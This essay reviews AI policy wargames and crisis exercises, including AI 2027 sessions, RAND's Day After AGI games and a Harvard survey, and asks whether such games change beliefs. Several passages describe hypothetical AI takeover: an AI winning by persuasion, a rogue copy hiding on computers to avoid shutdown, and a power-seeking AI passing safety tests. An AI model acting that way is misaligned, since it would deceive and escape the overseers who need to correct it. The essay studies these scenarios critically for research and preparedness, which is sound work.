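In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as people expect them to. The player acting as the AI drew the AI's goals from a range that included aligned, misaligned and mixed ones. The AIs won easily this time.

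Kwa's explanation is that China had little to bargain with because America had more computing power and more influence abroad. In the Plan A game, where America proposed the deal, even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing America to support China's counterproposal.

Simple algebra shows why it matters which government is worried. Suppose that without a deal America is sure to win the race, gaining *G* while China loses *L*, and that both face a chance *p* of a catastrophe that would do each of them damage *D*. Suppose also that a pause leaves both countries where they are now. A pause then makes China better off by *L* + *pD*, which is positive even if China thinks AI is perfectly safe. It makes America better off by *pD* − *G*, which is positive only if its leaders think the expected damage exceeds the gain. With *G* at 10 and *D* at 200, they should sign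 if they believe *p* is above 5%.

America's half of the calculation does not include China's own estimate of *p*. To get a deal, China would have to raise America's estimate of the danger or make winning worth less to America. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and wanted to see someone press for a deal early. There was little time for that, since the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

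Between the two sessions, China became cautious and the United States stopped being cautious, so the sessions can't be treated as an experiment in which only one actor changed.

| | China behaves as expected | China is cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US behaves as expected** | The ordinary exercise: most sessions end in superintelligence, which is sometimes aligned | The AIs won easily |
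| **US is cautious and competent** | The humans won easily | Kwa did not play this version |

The ordinary sessions are therefore the better comparison for each of his games. This comparison suggests that the result changes when America is cautious but might not when China is.

One session of each is weak evidence even for that. The AI's goals, some of the rulings and probably most of the players also differed. If caution made no difference and every session were a coin toss, the humans would still win the first game and lose the second a quarter of the time. Ten sessions of each would be far more informative, since nine human wins in one set and two in the other would be hard to explain by luck. But twenty sessions would take 80 hours of play and require 160 to 280 player places, and anyone who played twice would have learned from the first time.

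A single session can still produce an argument that people can check without the game. Kwa's point about bargaining power is one example. Another came from a round in which conventional missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered more, because it makes most new chips. If a month of Taiwanese production adds 2% to the world's stock and an attack destroys three-quarters of that stock, the same month's production adds 8% to what is left. A government that bombed data centres to slow AI down might therefore make a war over Taiwan more likely.

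Kwa also noticed a gap in the safety tests. The AI in his second game wanted power but had some ethical limits. It passed the American companies' tests because they mainly covered outrageous behaviour, which it would have avoided anyway. As far as he knows, nobody has good tests for power-seeking or persuasion in real systems, because it is difficult to build situations that would reveal them. He says he isn't sure what to do about this.

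### Animal advocates play the future

Nineteen leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw in September 2025 to play a version of the exercise focused on farming. Sentient Futures, which works on the future welfare of all sentient beings, organised the game and describes it in *AGI × Animals Wargame*. The group first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. It then wrote an animal-welfare scenario, tried it at a conference, and revised it for Warsaw.

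The Warsaw game had four rounds in three hours, and pairs of players shared most roles. Its scenario began in January 2029, with JD Vance as US president. China was introducing "Golden Wing", an AI system for raising caged chickens, at home and in parts of Africa. After the second round, the facilitators announced that American companies had built AGI.

Advocates campaigned against Golden Wing in several African regions, but had little effect because the chicken was cheap and easy to get. Vegan employees at a big AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until AGI made them replaceable, and the US government then ordered the company to fire them. The US had also banned meat grown from animal cells in the first round, which halted the industry there while other countries invested in it to secure their food supply. By the last round, the world seemed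 to be heading for war.

Sympathetic employees of AI companies became very rich and gave the movement hundreds of millions of dollars. Later, lobbying by meat companies helped persuade the government to freeze or revoke some groups' charitable status, and big funders stopped supporting animal-rights organisations. The coalition that the rights groups had formed early on with more moderate welfare groups then became essential.

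Sentient Futures concludes that public pressure takes too long, that concerns about food security outweigh concerns about animals when people fear war, and that advocates need good relations with AI companies. These conclusions are plausible, but some follow from the game's format. A campaign that needs years to work has little chance in a game with four rounds. The organisers found it notable that every run ended in escalation between America and China, but every run used a game built around an AI race between the two. They say that next time they would make players spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the race.

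One event suggests otherwise but gets less attention in their conclusions. When the European Union blocked Golden Wing chicken on regulatory grounds, China offered a cage-free version to get into the market. An importer's rules, rather than a protest, had improved conditions for the chickens. Advocates might reasonably put more effort into import standards before a crisis begins.

In the game, a frustrated donor to animal charities tried to assassinate the US president. The day after the game, a gunman killed the political activist Charlie Kirk, and Sentient Futures lists this among the real events that made the game's extremes seem less implausible. The organisers make too much of this coincidence. Kirk's murder shows that political violence happens in America, but it's no evidence that people who donate to animal charities will take it up.

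The most useful finding may be one participant's view that the animal organisations had been "woefully underprepared" and probably had no strategy at all. Even a charity that doesn't believe in Golden Wing can ask what it would do if it lost its tax status or received a hundred million dollars in a month, and see that it has no answer.

### The Endgame, and games that machines run

The Endgame, a live game by the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix, is similar to these exercises but larger. About 40 people tried it in Berkeley in 2026, shortly before Phoenix was due to run it at a conference for AI executives. Teams of about three played companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the American and Chinese governments, "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI". Over three rounds, the teams made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided what happened.

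The Endgame had almost no rules about resources. A company could release a new model, or a government could launch a cyberattack, just by saying so. America and China were soon at war. The three people playing the public complained for two rounds and then attempted something like a coup, which the game never resolved. Some players weren't sure whether the AI team represented a superintelligence or criminals using a powerful AI, two threats that call for very different responses.

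A game designer who took part thought the main weakness was the lack of limits, and proposed a successor with budgets of money, chips and talent. Budgets would stop a team from doing everything at once, though Intelligence Rising shows that such rules can themselves cause some of a game's results. The designer was also torn over whether to include victory conditions, because leaving them out felt more scientific but less fun.

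One player who tried both games thought they had learned about as much from The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, as from the AI Futures exercise, which took more than six hours. The player complained that in both games a busy game master had limited time to rule on creative plans, which could make the outcomes less realistic.

A computer could make those rulings faster. Contrary Research, part of an investment firm, built a game inspired by AI 2027 in which five teams submit their decisions privately and an AI game master works out what happens. Contrary Research advertises "no dice" and "no luck", and promises that the quality of a team's strategy will decide the outcome. But the outcome still depends on how the AI game master judges each plan, and a bold plan may beat a sound one because it is better written.

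The AI Futures Project wants to build an online version of its exercise, with language models playing the other characters and eventually millions of players. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* advertises for a developer to build it. An online version would remove the main obstacle to repeating a session. Researchers could run Optimal China a thousand times, with the same opening and different AI goals, and count the results. But the same model's habits would affect every session. If it made the mistake of always playing Xi Jinping as a reasonable man, a thousand runs would only make the results look more reliable than they were. The designer who played The Endgame also doubted that fifty copies of a language model could stand in for a room of people who act on emotion as well as incentives.

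### Playing a mind cleverer than one's own

Adler's difficulty affects all of these games, since somebody has to play a character who can out-think everyone in the room, and that player can't work out what the character would do just by trying harder.

The AI 2027 team ran into this when a reader asked why Agent-4, the misaligned AI in the story, took no precautions even though it could see that people might shut it down. The reader listed several precautions that seemed fairly safe. One of the scenario's authors replied that nothing of the kind had happened in the team's games, perhaps because the players lacked imagination, and called the objection the best the team had received so far. The author also gave other answers, including that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but mediocre at politics, and that taking precautions risks discovery.

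The organisers can get around part of the problem by starting the game when the AI is roughly as good as an excellent human engineer, a role a person can play. In later rounds, the player can at least set a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. If Adler can beat the humans with plans worse than a superintelligence would make, a superintelligence should be able to beat them too.

By contrast, a human victory over Adler would offer little reassurance, because a cleverer opponent might have won. The human victory in Kwa's first game is more credible, since the humans won by pausing before anyone had to play a superintelligence. Whether it would happen in reality depends on whether governments would agree to a pause and keep to it, which are decisions that human players can simulate.

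The lower bound also depends on the facilitator judging the AI's plans fairly, and it is easy to be too generous to a character who is supposed to be a genius. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a session in Washington, based on AI 2027, with well-known AI thinkers and people from government. The AI went rogue openly, which gave the players as clear a warning as they could have hoped for. They shut down AI around the world and unplugged the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. After discussing it at the end, the players largely agreed that they had lost, because the AI would probably find some way to regain power, possibly one they would never think of.

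The players may have been right, but nobody had to say how the AI would win, so the defeat rested on what they already believed about superintelligence. By that reasoning, humans lose any session in which one copy survives, however well they play. The events before the verdict are more informative. By unplugging everything, the players had also removed any AI that might have helped them against the surviving copy. The slow shutdown matters too, although a round can cover three months, so a delay of a few months may be only a round or two.

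The same issue is harder to avoid with persuasion. In Kwa's second game, he thought an AI could effectively take over by persuasion quite early, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. By then every important person needed AI advisers, and the AIs exploited any conflict between humans. They could even influence the people who wrote their rules, so an AI that obeyed its rules became dangerous once the rules had changed. No player can be superhumanly persuasive, so someone has to decide whether the president believes what the AI says. The game can help people think about what would follow if AI were that persuasive, but Kwa is not sure that real systems will be.

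One person also has to play what may be millions of AI copies, and a critic of Kwa's session expected them to have thousands or millions of different goals. An organiser replied that the five largest groups of AIs in that game controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people. One company's AIs made up 20% of the total at the start and slightly more than half at one point. Treating the AIs as a handful of factions is reasonable in that case, but it would work poorly for a world where computing power was spread more evenly.

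One suggestion for a future game is to let an online audience play the AI together. A few hundred people could work on many plans at once, giving the AI side some of the speed and breadth that a lone player lacks, though they would still not think of ideas that no human would have. Organisers could also give the AI player advantages that a person can use, such as seeing the other teams' secret orders or taking back a failed move. If the humans kept control against an opponent with these advantages, their win would mean considerably more than a win against Adler, who played the AI using dice.

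## RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND writes the whole crisis for its Day After AGI exercises before the players arrive, and it unfolds in much the same way whatever they decide. RAND can therefore present the same crisis to many groups and compare what they say. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, by contrast, one player's move can change the rest of the session.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains why RAND began the series. The effects of AGI could be enormous, but nobody knows what form they will take, so the US government probably can't deal with them mainly by making policy in advance. Smith and colleagues expect policy to develop through crises instead. Officials can still prepare for a crisis without knowing its details, for example by deciding who would call the AI companies.

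Ten to sixteen people play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, in which the heads of departments such as State, Defense and the Treasury agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the national security adviser, who chairs the meeting. Each scenario is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign that AI is about to transform society.

The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the committee, and the players ask questions, discuss the options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend a response. The expert then returns with a second briefing, usually with worse news, and the committee goes through the same steps again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first recommendation. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it.

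RAND asks only for light role-play. Someone playing the Treasury secretary should represent the Treasury's interests but need not imitate a real secretary. In some sessions, players draw on their own experience instead of playing officials. The story is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present. The resemblance lets officials use what they know about their own departments, but it also puts a much more powerful AI into a world with today's defences, although people would probably have used such AI to repair some of them.

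A session lasts two hours and requires no preparation. With thirteen players, each would have about nine minutes to speak even if the briefings took no time.

A notetaker records the issues on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made plans, they thought someone should write. RAND analysts who watched the sessions then compare the notes. The notetakers also record needs that players only imply. This is reasonable, since people in a hurry don't spell everything out, but it means some items on the final lists are the analysts' inferences.

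By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions with nine scenarios, according to Rich Girven, one of the RAND researchers involved. He counts more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours per session, that averages about 13 players each time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Players have included policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders.

### Two Moonshots

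RAND published its first report on the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), on 14 October 2025. It describes six sessions with the same scenario. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its AI has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks for direct government support.

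The players had to judge whether these claims were true. China's deadline might be wishful thinking, and a company that wants the government's help has a reason to exaggerate. Players also debated what was holding American companies back. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulations, and they considered giving companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

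Players disagreed about which danger mattered more. Those who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. In the algebra of a pause, the two groups disagree about *p*, the chance of a catastrophe, and *G*, what a country gains by winning.

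The argument about *G* was over whether the first country to build AGI would keep its advantage. If a rival can catch up in six months, coming second is unpleasant but bearable. If the leader can use its AI to stay ahead permanently, even risky measures may look justified. Players who expected a lasting advantage took more seriously the options that would help American AI but could destabilise relations with China. They also wanted to act faster than the government's normal procedures allow.

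Players' estimates of how much time they had depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Some definitions require an AI to match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly it could become superhuman. Two players could agree on what the company's system can do and still disagree on whether the president has a year or a week. The facilitator could prevent this by supplying a definition, but real officials would argue about it too, so it's useful to let the players do the same.

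Predd and colleagues emphasise that the government needs to understand advanced AI at home and abroad, and needs a framework for working with the companies that build it. Both suggestions are sensible, but they don't settle the argument about China because they would suit players on either side. A government laboratory could find out whether a company's AI does what the company claims, but it would have much more trouble finding out whether being first brings lasting power, which depends on how quickly rivals can copy the system and on what the leader does with it.

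### Robot Insurgency

RAND's report RR-A4231-1, by Smith and colleagues, covers four sessions held over two months from spring 2025. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. The US government can't tell who is responsible.

A week later in the story, the committee learns that AI agents did it on their own and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, so nobody knows their goals.

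Fifty people played, but only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same session.

| Session | Current or former top officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The officials included former deputy secretaries and current staff from the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. RAND invited people from offices that dealt with AI or that AGI might affect, then added people who had shown an interest or came recommended. A real committee would probably include more people who had never thought about the subject.

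All four groups spent the first turn trying to work out who was behind the attack. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks, which the United States could hardly request while mobilising against China.

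Smith and colleagues conclude that the government needs to be able to trace such attacks quickly. That would help, but the committee also has to decide how sure it needs to be before confronting China. Suppose that confronting an innocent China would be three times as bad as cooperating with a guilty one. If *p* is the probability that China did it, confrontation has an expected harm of 3(1 − *p*) and cooperation an expected harm of *p*. Confrontation is better only if *p* is above 75%, so a committee that is 60% sure should cooperate. Two members who accept the same evidence can still disagree if they weigh the two mistakes differently.

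Players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would take whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, cutting off data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The name is a little misleading, because some of these measures could do a lot of damage. The players said their emergency actions would have serious social and economic effects, and they asked for estimates that nobody could provide.

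They also didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down particular machines without shutting down everything. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, but they couldn't tell from it what to unplug first. After the second briefing, they wanted to know what the AI was trying to achieve and how to talk to it.

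In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also called for international cooperation, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should be in place before any such crisis.

Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to help, perhaps by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In two sessions, players who worked backwards from the crisis discussed putting shutdown switches in networked products, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. The security concern is serious because anyone who took control of the switches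 could turn off many machines at once.

Many players doubted that the government could do much by the second turn, since the AI had already spread so far. Smith and colleagues therefore focus mainly on preparation. Their three priorities are the ability to analyse AI systems and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan.

Given how RAND wrote the scenario, it is unsurprising that players asked for better ways to identify attackers and shut systems down. The first briefing does not identify the attacker, and the committee's first task is to decide how to respond to that uncertainty. The government is also considering a shutdown of digital systems from the start. The players' more detailed points are better evidence of what they contributed, such as the suggestion that switches may need to be physically built into machines because an AI could override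 software.

### Pandemics and unemployment

RAND has since published reports on more sessions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed by AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI made existing biological threats worse or changed them completely. They also had to decide whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models might stop unidentified attackers, but it would also hinder legitimate researchers, and players recognised that security could conflict with scientific and commercial progress. Their top request was for better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also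 help in a natural pandemic, so the case for it doesn't depend on the scenario being likely.

The latest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and colleagues, 2026), was published on 16 November 2026 and draws on 26 games about economic crisis and the roles of business and civil society. Sytsma and colleagues say that players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly, and they conclude that the disruption could outpace every tool the government has. But the games start from the premise that advanced AI causes profound economic disruption, so the players' agreement is weak evidence of how likely such disruption is. Players can tell RAND more about the government's tools, for example whether an unemployment office could cope with ten times as many claims.

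### Repeating the same crisis

In an open-ended game like the one Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, events soon differ from group to group. If one group attacks China and another doesn't, the reason may be something that happened earlier in the game. When every group gets the same fixed scenario, differences in their decisions are more likely to come from the participants. The comparison is imperfect in Robot Insurgency because RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between sessions.

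Repeating an exercise also turns up ideas that most groups miss. All four Robot Insurgency groups recommended large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, but players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telecommunications this would require. If a typical group has a 25% chance of noticing such a problem, the chance that at least one group notices it is 68% with four groups and 94% with ten.

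Agreement among a few groups is limited evidence that nearly all groups would agree. If 70% of all possible groups would raise an issue, all four groups in a sample of four would raise it 24% of the time. All ten in a sample of ten would do so only 3% of the time, so ten sessions give a much better idea of what nearly everyone would say.

The participants in session 3 of Robot Insurgency were mostly junior analysts, and those in session 4 were all current or former officials, yet both groups raised the same main issues. These issues may be so important that anyone would notice them, or the briefing may have led everyone to them, in which case RAND could have learned much the same from the analysts alone. Changing the briefing would help to show which explanation is right.

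RAND plans something similar for future sessions, in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly or may start with better-protected infrastructure. At present the exercises mainly explore how experts see a problem, the first of Bartels's purposes for policy games. Comparing groups with and without a tracing tool would test whether the tool helps. If both argued just as much about China, attribution would matter less than the first four sessions suggested. A budget would also force players to choose among the capabilities they ask for.

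A drawback of a fixed scenario is that it doesn't change in response to players' decisions. A Robot Insurgency group could recommend confronting China in the first turn, but no Chinese player would respond, and a week later the AI would be loose just as if the group had recommended cooperation. Players find out that they blamed the wrong culprit, but they don't have to deal with the war they might have started. Similarly, players in Two Moonshots can easily recommend an understanding with China because nobody in the room can refuse it.

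The exercises also reveal little about long-term effects. Robot Insurgency covers about a week, so a committee can cut off data centres without having to deal with later bankruptcies or an election. A game of Intelligence Rising covers at least eight years.

Girven says the exercises are for preparedness, not prediction. Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view and don't claim that their list of useful capabilities is complete. They plan to judge which policies are best only after running each scenario many more times. The four sessions show what some informed people wanted in a crisis, but RAND doesn't claim they show what would work.

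Girven makes a stronger claim elsewhere, writing that the sessions reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. To show that, RAND would need to score decisions against a standard and compare sessions that differed in little except how fast the technology advanced. Smith and colleagues report no such scores.

### A simulation with China in the room

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a crisis simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. According to its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants first discussed the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Later they learned of possible foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and signs that China might have built AGI.

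Some participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China. Unlike in RAND's committee, an American proposal for cooperation could therefore meet a player representing China with different priorities. But the institute describes only one session, so it can't separate the effect of the scenario from the views of that particular group. It had also briefed the players on the scenario's risks just before they played, which makes their concern about those risks less informative.

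One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events, and that writing one to cover them all seemed impossible. RAND's players still wanted someone to write plans. Both can be right, since a government can plan how to shut down a data centre even if it can't plan for every AI crisis.

### Effects on policy

No public record connects either organisation's exercises to a law, a budget or a government plan. RAND says its games can inform policy but gives no example of a policy they have changed. The institute said it would use its results in its next phase of research, on loss of control and human oversight of AI. The exercises may have had effects that outsiders can't see, because serving officials took part in RAND's games and governments keep many crisis plans secret.

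Games have had a more visible influence on research. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* uses games, interviews and earlier literature to support its finding that businesses and civil society are well placed to help manage the risks of transformative AI. AI companies have also worked on "day after" scenarios for a public revolt, according to *Scoop*, an Axios article (Curi, 2026), but the shared phrase is not evidence that they got the idea from RAND.

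The exercises may matter most for their effect on the players, some of whom could one day sit on the real committee. RAND noticed such an effect thirty years ago in exercises about attacks on computer networks. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic War ... in Cyberspace*, reported that participants took the danger far more seriously as they learned about it and debated it.

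## Whether playing changes what people believe

People who run AI games often say that players leave with different views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that Intelligence Rising can change players' beliefs a great deal, which they had not expected. Players became willing to discuss changes from AI that they might have found too speculative to raise at work. Many also arrived fairly confident about how AI would develop and left more aware of the uncertainty.

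The facilitators describe these observations as impressions from talking to players during and just after games. Players tended to worry about privacy and disinformation early in a game and about catastrophe later. This shift may not reflect a change of belief, because the AI in the game also becomes more dangerous, and players who talk about catastrophe in later turns may only be describing what is happening in the game.

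Players didn't accept everything the game suggested. They often objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to "capture the future". The facilitators aren't sure whether this was realism or a lack of imagination, and they mention the East India Company as a precedent.

Better evidence exists but remains unpublished. CSER said that the organisers survey players before and after the game, and that academic publications would follow "shortly". In 2024, Technology Strategy Roleplay said it had not yet published its findings from evaluations going back to 2019, and that a paper on players' attitudes, knowledge and behaviour was in preparation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues promised results from surveys and interviews a year later. None of these results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The delay may only mean that a small charity was busy, but nobody else can learn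 from the surveys until the results are published.

Other AI games have produced little evidence about whether playing changes people's beliefs. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) ran a large game about AI ethics with many competing teams, and afterwards said it still had to interview the players and analyse the data. *AI 2027* has had far more readers than any of these games has had players, but there also seems to be no published survey of readers' views before and after reading it.

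The closest studies concern present-day AI or the effect of ordinary arguments. In *Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026), 16 teenage girls rated the statement "Bias in AI is not harmful" before and after a game at a summer workshop. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts, who rated nine statements before and after some reading, including one that human-level AI is too far away to worry about. Neither design can show whether spending an afternoon in a role such as the president of China, in a scenario about future AI, changes what a player believes.

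### Negotiating the climate

The best-measured game of a similar kind is World Climate, where players negotiate a climate treaty. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) covers 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. Players represented the United States, China, India, the European Union and two groups of other nations. They pledged emissions cuts, and a computer model calculated the resulting warming. The first round of pledges always fell short, often leaving warming at around 3.3°C, and the players then negotiated again. Sessions lasted one and a half to three hours.

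The researchers converted each survey answer to a scale from 0 to 1. An effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. For urgency, the effect size is 0.05 ÷ 0.13, or 0.38. By the usual convention, 0.3 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What the survey measured | Before | After | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that people are the main cause of climate change | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
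| Understanding how carbon dioxide builds up in the air | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Knowing the likely impacts | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Feeling that the problem is urgent | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Feeling hopeful | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intending to act | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

These changes are modest, and the players themselves reported larger ones. After the game, 81% said it had made them more motivated to address climate change, including 40% who said much more motivated, while their intention to act had risen by 0.04. The two questions are not identical, and people who already intended to do a lot had little room to increase, but the difference is a good reason not to rely on asking players whether a game changed them.

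Rooney-Varga and colleagues found much larger gains among people who started with low scores. In the least worried third, urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, an effect size of 0.86, while the most worried third hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the game works well for people who begin with little interest. That may be true, but some of the pattern would appear even if the game had no effect. People's answers vary a little from day to day, and the lowest third includes people who happened to answer low that day and will, on average, answer higher next time.

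The study is less open to the objection that only enthusiasts play, because 44% of the sample had to attend the session as part of a course unrelated to climate. Their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. Among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, the share who knew that people are the main cause of climate change rose from 65% to 83%.

Players who came to feel more urgency or hope also tended to become more willing to act, but players who learned more about the climate did not. Other differences between players might explain this correlation. If the feelings did make players more willing to act, a vivid AI game could make people eager to do something about AI without teaching them much about it.

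### What carries over to AI

In World Climate, as in the AI games, people spend a few hours representing governments, bargain face to face and see the joint result of their choices. It's therefore reasonable to expect an AI game to have some immediate effect on how urgent the subject feels to players.

The learning in World Climate is harder to carry over to games about AI. Its computer model closely reproduces the climate record since 1850, so players surprised by the effect of their pledges are learning something true. Carbon dioxide does keep building up as long as emissions exceed what the land and oceans absorb. In Intelligence Rising, a surprised player has learned what the designers and the facilitator think would happen.

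Even accidental features of a game may change what players believe. This seems to have happened in another climate game, about tipping points, which are large changes, such as the loss of a coral reef, that are hard to reverse once they start. In 2018 and 2019, 84 people played it at seven workshops, and 42 of them, mostly scientists, completed surveys before and after. The game covered 25 years, during which the northern forests never reached their tipping point, and players afterwards thought this danger was further away than they had before. A random draw each round also decided whether the Arctic's summer sea ice would collapse. The ice survived in most sessions, and players came away thinking its collapse was less likely, the opposite of what the designers wanted.

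AI games have the same weakness. If the final roll in Intelligence Rising goes well, players may leave thinking that a rushed AI is safer than they had believed, although the roll provides no evidence about real AI.

The tipping-points players also had little room to become more worried, since 85% were very concerned at the start. The same would probably be true of players who already work on AI risk. On a five-point scale, the tipping-points players' average concern rose from 4.46 to 4.62, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet most players who spoke in the discussion afterwards said they had become more concerned. The scale may have been too coarse to register the change, or people whose views had stayed the same may have had less to say.

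### A climate game against a fantasy game

Neither of these climate studies had a comparison group, but *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* (Muradova and Beauvais, 2025) did. The study randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to one of two kinds of online story game. In the climate game, people played their future selves about a hundred years from now and made decisions during floods, fires and food shortages. In the other, people played heroes fighting winged beasts on an imaginary island.

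The climate game had a strong emotional effect. British players scored 0.26 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of empathy and concern than people who played the fantasy game, a difference of more than one standard deviation. They also felt sadder and more helpless. But they were no more likely to believe that the climate was changing, to support taxes on fossil fuels or to sign a petition. The American results were much the same.

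People's stated intention to discuss climate change rose after playing in both British groups, including the one that played a fantasy game about fighting winged beasts, which is unlikely to have caused the rise. Everyone had also read half a page about climate change before the game, and that probably explains most of it. Without the fantasy group, readers would naturally have credited the climate game with the whole rise.

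Muradova and Beauvais think two effects may have cancelled each other out, with empathy strengthening people's beliefs about climate change and hopelessness perhaps weakening them. Their statistical analysis fits this, but they assigned people to games and not to levels of empathy, so those who felt the most empathy may already have cared most about the climate.

The result may not apply to role-play in a room, because these players read a story alone for about 20 minutes, every path ended badly, and nobody had to persuade anybody else. British players of the fantasy game also averaged 4.31 out of 5 on whether the climate is changing, so that score had little room to rise. Still, the experiment is a clear example of a game upsetting people without changing their opinions. An AI game could do the same, and a facilitator judging by the players' faces would probably think it had worked.

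### An hour at Harvard

A talk can also shift people's views on AI, at least for an evening. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a book event at Harvard University with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

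Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after the event about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The median rose by 20 points, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People had to choose from seven ranges, including 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the midpoint of each. With 89 answers, the median is the 45th in order of size. If 44 people had chosen 60% or more beforehand, one person moving from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range would have raised the median by 20 points. In fact, 29 people moved up, 6 moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

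The event had the most effect on people who knew little about the subject. The 15 who said they had heard only a little about it raised their estimates by 12 points on average. The 10 who called themselves experts lowered theirs by an average of 4 points, but only two of them changed their answers, so this is weak evidence of an effect on experts. Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they had known.

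In a pilot that Noah Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, 79% of people said they were more concerned after spending an average of only three minutes with material about catastrophic risks from AI. As with World Climate, this kind of question encourages people to say yes. At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, 61% didn't change their estimate.

A rise in concern after an AI game is weak evidence that the role-play caused it, because players also hear a briefing, talk to experts and spend several hours thinking about a subject they may usually ignore. To be worth running instead of an hour's talk, a four-hour game should have a larger or more lasting effect, or teach something the talk can't. Nobody has published a comparison of the two.

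### Who answers and what they say

People who come to an event about AI risk are unusual. The Harvard audience's median estimate was 50% before anyone had spoken. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question, though unlike the Harvard question, it did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. A game that persuades volunteers may be less persuasive to a minister who was told to attend.

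The people who complete both surveys are also a selected group. Rooney-Varga and colleagues could use the answers of only 42% of World Climate participants. They checked for bias in several ways and found little, although people who completed both surveys were better educated and had intended from the start to do more about the climate. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they were unconvinced. If everyone outside the 89 kept the same view, the average rise across the whole audience was about 3 points instead of 6.

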